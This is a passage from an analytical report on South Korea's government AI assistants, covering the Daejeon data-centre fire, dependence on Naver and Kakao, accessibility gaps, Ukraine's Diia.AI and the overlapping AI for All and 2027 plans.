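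A similar fire today would probably shut down Kakao's version of the AI National Secretary, but users could still go to Naver, Government24 or a community centre. The OECD considers having a public alternative an important protection, though it wants the government to assess its dependence on Naver and Kakao.

Three years later, the government's data centre in Daejeon also caught fire. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement to keep them away from the computers, a precaution the centre had adopted after the SK C&C fire. One battery sparked and set the room alight.

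All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, including Government24. Staff restored 693 of them in Daejeon by 14 November and moved the other 16 to Daegu, where the last came back on 30 December. Full recovery took 95 days, according to the National AI Strategy Committee (2026), in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*. The cabinet approved 178.2 billion won from reserve funds for the recovery.

The state took far longer than Kakao to restore service, but it also had more to repair. The Daejeon fire destroyed a whole server room, while most of Kakao's servers had only lost power.

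Poor preparation made the damage worse. None of the systems at the government's data centres ran in two places at once, so no second copy could take over immediately. In March 2024 one agency asked for a backup for a system in the most important category. The following month the centre told it to wait for a policy on such backups.

The law on private data centres had also become stricter after 2022, while public ones fell behind. In June 2025, 69.5% of the public facilities running the two most important categories of system still had no separate battery room.

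So moving the chat onto a government server wouldn't necessarily make it more reliable. The AI National Secretary also needs the ministry's certificate system, and the apps give people more ways to reach that system but don't replace it.

Under the committee's plan, the most vital systems, such as resident registration, would run in two centres and recover within an hour. Its task force proposed finishing this work by 2028, and the Daejeon centre is due to close by 2030. The plan would keep confidential data in public data centres and move the rest to private cloud services.

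This would make the state more dependent on private companies behind the scenes as well. The task force included Kakao's head of infrastructure, Naver Cloud's chief information officer, and managers from several other cloud companies. They know far more than most officials about keeping large services running, but some of their employers could win business from the plan.

### What the companies see

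The OECD chapter also reports that the apps need to store very little personal data because they reach government systems through programming interfaces. This account is based on information presented to the OECD in June 2024, well before the chat service opened. It doesn't cover what users write in the chat, which the companies also receive.

Some people may prefer a company they know to a government office. The OECD's overall assessment found that only 43% of South Koreans believe public agencies would use their personal data for legitimate purposes. A comparable figure for Naver and Kakao would show whether private apps reduce or worsen this lack of trust.

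### Restaurants after a booking

Naver's restaurant recommendations are useful to four people who want dinner after tennis. They also send users to Naver's own local listings, so a booking made through a public service brings business to one company.

The ministry accepted some of this from the start. According to the OECD, it hoped to draw on the strengths of private apps, including tailored suggestions and having everything in one place. A restaurant suggestion does little harm if it comes after the booking and the user can ignore it.

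It would be more worrying if commercial information influenced which facility people book. The Asia Business Daily reported at launch that users could get facility recommendations "connected to local restaurant information", which leaves it unclear whether restaurants are suggested after a facility is chosen or affect the choice. If Naver favoured a court because the restaurants beside it advertised, someone could miss a cheaper or closer court. There is no evidence that this happens.

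The temptation may grow as the service expands. The ministry wants the AI National Secretary to offer information when people have a baby, move house or start a business, and Kakao plans to suggest services that suit a user's situation. People also spend a lot of money at these times, so a new parent asking about child benefit is an attractive customer for pram sellers.

The ministry could address much of this by setting a few conditions on access to its systems. It could require the companies to finish the official task before suggesting anything else, label paid recommendations and keep advertising out of requests for certificates. It is unclear whether the agreement contains any of these conditions.

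### Two companies and a promised platform

Toss, which delivered most of the 2021 relief notices, is not part of the AI pilot, and there is no sign that the ministry held an open competition. By contrast, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose the three AI for All groups from six bidders after written and presentation rounds, according to Financial News' *"AI for All" to Be Built by SK Telecom, Kakao, and KT* (2026).

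There are reasonable arguments for starting with only Naver and Kakao. Few other companies have both their own large language model and an app that most of the population uses, and each additional partner adds another connection to secure. Other apps can offer electronic certificates without the AI chat, as Toss does. But Naver and Kakao will have many months to learn from real requests before any competitor can join.

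At the launch in March, the ministry announced plans for an intermediary platform to bring in more private AI companies. The platform would presumably give them a standard way to connect to public services, instead of a separate arrangement for each company.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the platform had opened. The ministry's work report lists pension services as the next addition to the AI National Secretary, but neither the report nor 박's account of the strategy that the ministry presented to the cabinet in August mentions the platform. The ministry may still be working on it, but other companies have no date for the promised platform.

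More openness about the existing arrangement would help outsiders judge it. The OECD points out that South Korean agencies don't have to list their AI systems in a public register. The Dutch government's voluntary register lists each system's purpose, the data it uses, whether it advises or decides, and the authority responsible.

### Ukraine's state-owned channel

Ukraine put its assistant on Diia, the state's own portal for public services, instead of in private apps. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation opened the assistant, Diia.AI, in September 2025. At launch, users could ask questions and get an income certificate through the chat. South Korea's AI Government24, also on a state portal, issued no documents when it opened six months later, while the AI National Secretary could issue about 100 at launch.

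The Ukrainian state controls the portal, but the language model is Google's Gemini. A state-owned channel prevents a company from placing its restaurant listings beside a public service, but the state may still depend on a private company for the AI, and in Ukraine's case that company is foreign. Naver and Kakao each control both the app and the model, but they are South Korean, which should make it easier for the ministry to supervise them.

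We found no results for Ukraine's Diia.AI that are comparable with AI Government24's June figures. Diia.AI shows that a state portal can issue a document by chat, but it does not yet show that a state channel is more accurate or reaches more people.

### Older and disabled people

The Electronic Government Act requires agencies to make sure that people don't have difficulty using online services because of their economic, regional, physical or social circumstances. Agencies can't meet this duty solely through an app that "the vast majority" uses, because the people who don't use it are often those with the greatest difficulties.

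The figures found on digital skills are old. *The Introducing voice-based public services* (Song, 2022) cites a 2021 government analysis that put internet use at 70% for people in their 20s and 40.9% for those in their 60s. The rate was 57.3% for people with physical disabilities, 40.6% for those with visual impairments and 37.8% for those with hearing or speech impairments.

A rate of 70% is far too low for ordinary internet use among young South Koreans, so the analysis probably measured something narrower or covered a particular group. The differences between the rates are more useful than the rates themselves, and suggest that a service can work for a wheelchair user but not for someone who is blind.

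Kakao says its voice feature lets anyone use public services easily. Seoul Shinmun credited it with improving access for people with weak digital skills, but there are no published figures on how many of them use it or succeed with it. Song's study supports the general idea of voice services, but its evidence comes from five experts questioned by email and from a small online survey, which is unlikely to have reached the people who most need help getting online.

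Speaking a request should help someone with poor eyesight or stiff fingers, but they still have to find the service, prove their identity and check the result. For a blind user, much depends on whether the phone's screen reader can read the buttons, the confirmation screen and the certificate. Voice doesn't help a deaf user, who may find the typed chat much easier than phoning an office.

Watching disabled people use the service before it opens is the surest way to find such problems. In interviews with Korean public institutions, the OECD found that they did not regularly test accessibility while designing and building services. Many thought training users would help more than making the services more intuitive. The OECD's later Digital Government Outlook still rated South Korea's testing of digital services as less developed than its service standards and its access across different channels.

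These findings cover the government as a whole, and it is unclear how much testing the two pilots had. The ministry's detailed accessibility rules for public AI services are due in February 2027, almost a year after both pilots opened.

Government24 already has a simplified screen for older users, and 최 reports that the site will also let users make requests by voice. Older people might then find it easier to use than the private apps, which were meant to save them from having to use the government site.

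### Foreign residents and people without an account

South Korea's design principles for digital government list foreigners among the people services should include. A language model may well understand a request in English or Vietnamese, but that is little help if the buttons and the identity check are only in Korean. It is unclear which languages either version supports, or whether the 100 or so certificates on offer include the separate registration certificate for foreign residents.

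The ministry has a more definite language plan for a different service, which 박 reports will provide disaster and safety information in 22 languages.

Someone without a Naver or Kakao account can use Government24 on a computer. People without a computer or smartphone need a kiosk, an office or another person's help. The ministry plans to let parents get certificates online for their minor children, but this wouldn't cover an adult who helps an elderly mother. That adult may find it easiest to use the mother's phone and identity credentials, which makes it harder to tell who made a request.

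### Offices, home visits and phone calls

Many of these people are still best served by an official at a community centre, who can ask what a document is for, notice a misunderstanding and hand over a paper copy. The ministry plans to expand the one-stop teams in local governments and add experienced staff, so it isn't treating the chat services as a reason to cut counter service.

The ministry has better figures for home visits than for the voice feature. During the 2026 programme of payments to help with high fuel prices, officials visited people who had difficulty getting around and took 289,000 applications, about 83% of them outside the Seoul region. Because these applications came from people with a known difficulty, they are much stronger evidence of wider access than a count of website visits.

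AI can also reach people who don't use apps. In 2023 the ministry, Naver and SK Telecom began testing automated phone calls to people at risk, such as older residents living alone. The trial started with 4,000 people in four cities and expanded to 16 more local governments in 2024. The software alerts welfare staff if it detects signs of distress or if nobody answers. The OECD calls the trial a success but gives no figures for how many people got help as a result or how many were missed.

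The ministry also planned to begin testing automatic applications by December 2026. The system would apply for a benefit when someone meets the conditions. This could help someone who has never heard of the benefit and doesn't own a smartphone more than any chat service could, if the government's records about them are correct.

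## How does it fit with AI for All and the single assistant planned for 2027?

South Koreans may soon have several government-backed assistants that do similar jobs. AI for All, a free service from a different ministry, is due to open on 15 December 2026 in three versions, one of them inside KakaoTalk, where the AI National Secretary already runs. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety also plans to combine its own services into a single assistant from 2027 and to call it the AI National Secretary too.

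### What AI for All is

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced AI for All on 13 July 2026. It promised everyone in the country a free, unlimited chatbot that runs on South Korean language models. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted to reduce reliance on foreign AI services, whose owners restrict the free versions and can raise prices or withdraw them. The ministry also hoped to narrow the digital divide.

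AI for All included public services from the start. At a briefing for bidders on 21 July, officials said each winning company would have to launch both a general chatbot and a public-service agent in December. The agent would tell people about services they might need, check whether they qualify and apply for them, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. It would do more than either pilot. Kakao's pension service can check eligibility and submit an application, but only after the user asks.

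The companies can't charge for these basic functions, though they may sell advertising or charge for specialised ones. At least 50% of the AI they use must come from South Korean models that meet the government's standard for independent development, and at least 30% from domestic models made by other companies. The 80% minimum reported elsewhere is probably the sum of these two shares. Foreign models are allowed only for work that domestic ones can't yet do, such as very difficult reasoning.

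On 28 August the science ministry chose groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. It gave the top-ranked group 256 Nvidia B200 AI chips and the other two 128 each, but kept the scores and ranking secret at the companies' request, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. From 2027 the government plans to help pay for running the services.

The target for AI for All is at least 10 million monthly users, according to *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* (박, 2026). It is unclear whether each service has to reach that number or all three together. Monthly users would be a better measure than the "cumulative users" the Ministry of the Interior and Safety reported for AI Government24, because the same person should count only once a month. But the companies could meet the target with people who use the services for other things, such as recipes, and never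 use a public service.

### How the three services differ

All three groups want their AI to complete tasks as well as answer questions. The table shows what they had planned by late November.

| | SK Telecom | KT | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to find it | App, website, phone calls and text messages | App, website, the Daum search portal, Genie TV and partners' sites | KakaoTalk, a website and phone calls |
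| Main language models | A.X K2 | KT's own model and others, including Upstage's | Kanana and LG's EXAONE |
| Government tasks | 83 certificates through Government24, and calls to public offices | Telling people about benefits they can apply for | Applications for public services |
| Other tasks | Hospital bookings and calls to restaurants | Comparing products, fashion and property | Shopping, bookings and payments |

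SK Telecom's plan differs most from the pilots. People could phone or text a number without installing anything, and the AI could also make calls for them. A company manager said that to book a restaurant, the AI would call from the user's own number, introduce itself as an AI agent, and ask about free tables, parking or whether dogs are allowed (김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*).

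최 and 윤 report that it would also call public offices to check information. This could work even if an office has no programming interface, since the AI would only need its phone number. But officials would have to decide what they may tell an AI that is supposedly calling for a citizen.

Phone access should help older people who find apps difficult. But certificates may be harder to get by phone, because SK Telecom plans to issue them using PASS, the mobile carriers' identity app.

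KT has emphasised reminders more than documents. In its demonstration video, the AI tells a self-employed delivery worker that a vehicle inspection is due, finds a nearby centre, helps book a slot and adds it to the calendar. To do this, it has to store earlier conversations and the user's habits, whereas AI Government24 deletes personal details when a conversation ends. KT's version would be more convenient for the delivery worker, but a leak would expose more personal data.

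Kakao wants people to search, apply, book and pay in one KakaoTalk conversation. It is also building a marketplace where outside developers can offer their own agents, and working on checks to stop those agents from taking personal data without permission.

### What the closed test showed

The science ministry had planned a test version for late September, but the closed test began on 16 October, to check how complete the services were and how well they carried out tasks, according to *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026). The government held its first inspection that day, also in private.

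No results were found from either, so it is unclear how often the services completed a task or what went wrong. Two days before the test, SK Telecom was still developing the functions that act for users and looking into problems with identity checks, security and payments.

On 1 December the test was still limited to people connected with the services, according to *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026). These testers probably know more about AI than most of the public, so they are unlikely to have found all the problems a first-time user would.

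The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that day that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. It is unclear which services he meant or how performance was measured. The figure is also weak evidence of how well AI for All would handle government tasks, because even a model that writes excellent letters can't get a certificate unless it is connected to the system that issues them.

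It is unclear how much AI for All will be able to do on 15 December. Bae said the chatbot would help with taxes and government certificates, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), but "help" could mean issuing a certificate or only explaining how to get one. He also said that public AI services would join gradually and that the finished form might not arrive until the end of 2027.

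최 and 윤 report that specialised agents will follow in 2027, including one for train tickets and one for public benefits. The July plan had required a working public-service agent in December, so the government seems to have accepted a more limited start.

### Where the two programmes overlap

Kakao is in both programmes, using KakaoTalk and its own Kanana model in each. KakaoTalk users will be able to open AI for All from their friends tab or chat list, and someone who wants a resident registration certificate could reasonably try either service.

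The July rules require AI for All to be a separate service, so Kakao can't just rename the existing one. AI for All could still pass a certificate request to the AI National Secretary, because the rules allow links to existing services. It is unclear whether Kakao plans this.

Naver, the other company in the pilot, does not lead any of the three groups, and 안 and 정 do not list it as a partner. It could still have a minor role, because SK Telecom is working with 31 companies and institutions and the coverage lists only some of them. If it has no role, the Naver app will offer the AI National Secretary but no version of AI for All.

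SK Telecom's certificates overlap with those in the pilots. It covers 83 types, slightly fewer than the roughly 100 in the AI National Secretary, and both include the resident registration certificate. AI Government24 is due to start issuing that certificate by chat in December. By 2027, people may therefore be able to request it from four AI services, as well as from the ordinary website, a kiosk or a community centre.

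Some duplication is useful as a backup, but the companies and ministries would have to update several sets of instructions whenever a document's rules change.

Kakao has suggested a closer connection. Its vice president Kim Se-woong said in October that the company had separated the screen people see from the system behind it, so people could use that system through either KakaoTalk or Government24. This is Kakao's idea for its own product, and there is no sign that the Ministry of the Interior and Safety has agreed to it.

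### What people want from it

In November 2026, Financial News published a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, which it had commissioned from the polling company Opensurvey. When asked which functions of AI for All they wanted to use, 68.5% chose searching for information and getting answers. Guidance on government support and public services, including help with applying, came second with 38.6%.

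The two figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one function. Nearly four in ten is strong interest for government paperwork. But the survey combined guidance and applications in one answer, so it doesn't show how many people would let an AI apply on their behalf. Many of the 38.6% may only want to know which benefits they can get.

The survey also left out everyone aged 60 and over. SK Telecom's phone service is partly meant for them, and they may be entitled to benefits they have never heard of. Their answers could have been quite different from those of younger people.

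### No common rule on access

A private assistant can do only as much government work as public bodies allow. The industry source complained to Financial News that there was no common rule on access, and expected this to make AI for All harder to develop while public bodies refuse to open their records to companies in general.

Both sides have a point. A company can't build a reliable benefits agent without knowing which records it will be able to check. But a common rule could specify which kinds of data an assistant may use, for what purpose and under what conditions, without granting general access. This is roughly what experts asked for.

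Experts also warned that AI for All could end up as "half" a service that works only with the companies in its three groups. Shopping and financial sites abroad have already refused access to AI agents, and South Korean companies outside the groups could do the same.

The government planned to settle access after seeing the closed test results and before the launch. Talks between ministries on opening public data began around the end of August. According to 최 and 윤, the talks were still going on in late November, less than three weeks before the launch date. This may be one reason the specialised agents are not due until 2027.

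The AI National Secretary avoided much of this problem by starting with two functions whose systems the Ministry of the Interior and Safety already ran. It is unclear whether Kakao can use its access to those systems for AI for All or needs new permission.

### The AI National Secretary of 2027

On 25 August 2026 the Ministry of the Interior and Safety presented the cabinet with a strategy for what it called the world's best "AI democratic government". The ministry plans to link Government24, the National Secretary alerts and the benefits notifier from 2027 and offer them as one personalised AI National Secretary, according to 박's August report.

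The benefits notifier tells people about government benefits so that they don't have to search for each one. The ministry planned to expand it to about 7,500 benefits by the end of 2026, Digital Today reports. The notifier finds a benefit, the alerts can deliver a message about it, and Government24 has the application form. At present, a new parent may have to use all three. The combined assistant could tell them about a child benefit, answer their questions and take them to the form in one conversation.

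The 2027 version would be a much wider service than the current AI National Secretary, despite the name. It would combine the government's own services and contact people first, whereas the pilot acts only when asked. 박 doesn't report whether it will run in Naver and KakaoTalk, on Government24 or both, or what will happen to the pilot's facility bookings.

The shared name could also make future usage figures misleading. When the ministry combines the services, it could count everyone signed up for the alerts as a user of the AI National Secretary, even if few had typed a question. Separate figures for alerts, questions and completed applications would avoid this.

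The same strategy includes 24-hour AI advice in five fields: welfare, safety, tax, farming, and food and medicines. A taxpayer could ask which deductions they qualify for and when their return is due, and a farmer could ask about a crop disease. It is unclear whether people will get this advice through the combined assistant or five separate services.

### One place for every application

The ministry has an even larger project, an integrated platform for *minwon*, a Korean term that covers requests, applications and complaints to public bodies. An AI would work out what a person needs, suggest a solution and connect the relevant systems, so the person could follow a case from start to finish in one place. The ministry plans to link Government24 and the National Petition Center first and other ministries' systems later, according to Digital Today.

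Someone opening a restaurant, for example, may need approvals from several offices. The AI National Secretary could at most fetch some of the documents, while the new platform would have to send each application to the right office and track the replies. Staff would still handle complicated cases. The ministry planned to try out "complaint managers" in 22 cities, counties and districts, with two to five in each.

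The platform comes from the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan published in February. The plan has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, most with a deadline and a named ministry. These are the most relevant ones:

| Work | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics standards for public AI | Ministry of the Interior and Safety | End of June 2026 |
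| Plan for the integrated platform | Ministry of the Interior and Safety | End of September 2026 |
| Shared AI system for government bodies | Ministry of the Interior and Safety, with the science ministry | End of 2026 |
| Impact assessment for public AI | Ministry of the Interior and Safety | End of 2026 |
| Measures against AI agents misusing their powers or leaking data | Science ministry and Personal Information Protection Commission | End of 2026 |
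| Use of ministries' AI results in budgets and performance reviews | Several ministries | From 2027 |

The September deadline was only for a plan, so the platform could take much longer. It is unclear whether the ministry finished the plan on time.

The action plan also sets principles for all public services. People should be able to use every government service with one ID, and there must be a way to prove their identity without a smartphone. Members of the public must test each service before it is finished, and the senior official in charge must take part and try it personally. Each service must publish its average loading time and its failures, which would show whether AI Government24 had fixed the delays that made people leave.

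Another principle is that the government should stop asking people for documents it already holds and have them approve access to the record instead. The plan would gradually extend this to banks and telecoms companies, so a tenant applying for a loan could let the bank see their registered address without requesting or sending a certificate. Issuing certificates, the pilot's main function, could then become much less important.

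The plan also calls for open programming interfaces, so that private companies can build public services into their own products, and for standard guidelines on using them. The guidelines would give all the assistants the same technical way to connect, but they wouldn't settle the dispute over access, because a company could connect and still lack legal permission to see a record.

### Who will do what?

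In its account of a meeting on 4 September, Money Today's *Just by speaking, you can apply and pay* reports that the science ministry will support links between AI for All and "public AI agents". *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* (Han, 2026) lists these links among the work to finish before the launch. This suggests that public bodies will build agents for their own services and that AI for All will connect to them, but neither article names the agents or says who will maintain the connections. None of the sources found explains how the two ministries will divide the work.

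These plans overlap on benefits. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety has a benefits notifier and plans to build it into the 2027 assistant. KT also wants to tell people about benefits, and the agency that supports AI for All plans its own benefits agent for 2027. A person could get the same notice three times, or get conflicting answers from different assistants about whether they qualify.

A sensible arrangement would be for the Ministry of the Interior and Safety to maintain one set of benefit rules and one application process for every assistant to use. The companies could then compete on how well they understand questions and explain answers. The ministry's work on standardised data for AI Government24 would be a good start, but there is no sign yet that the AI for All groups will have to use that data.
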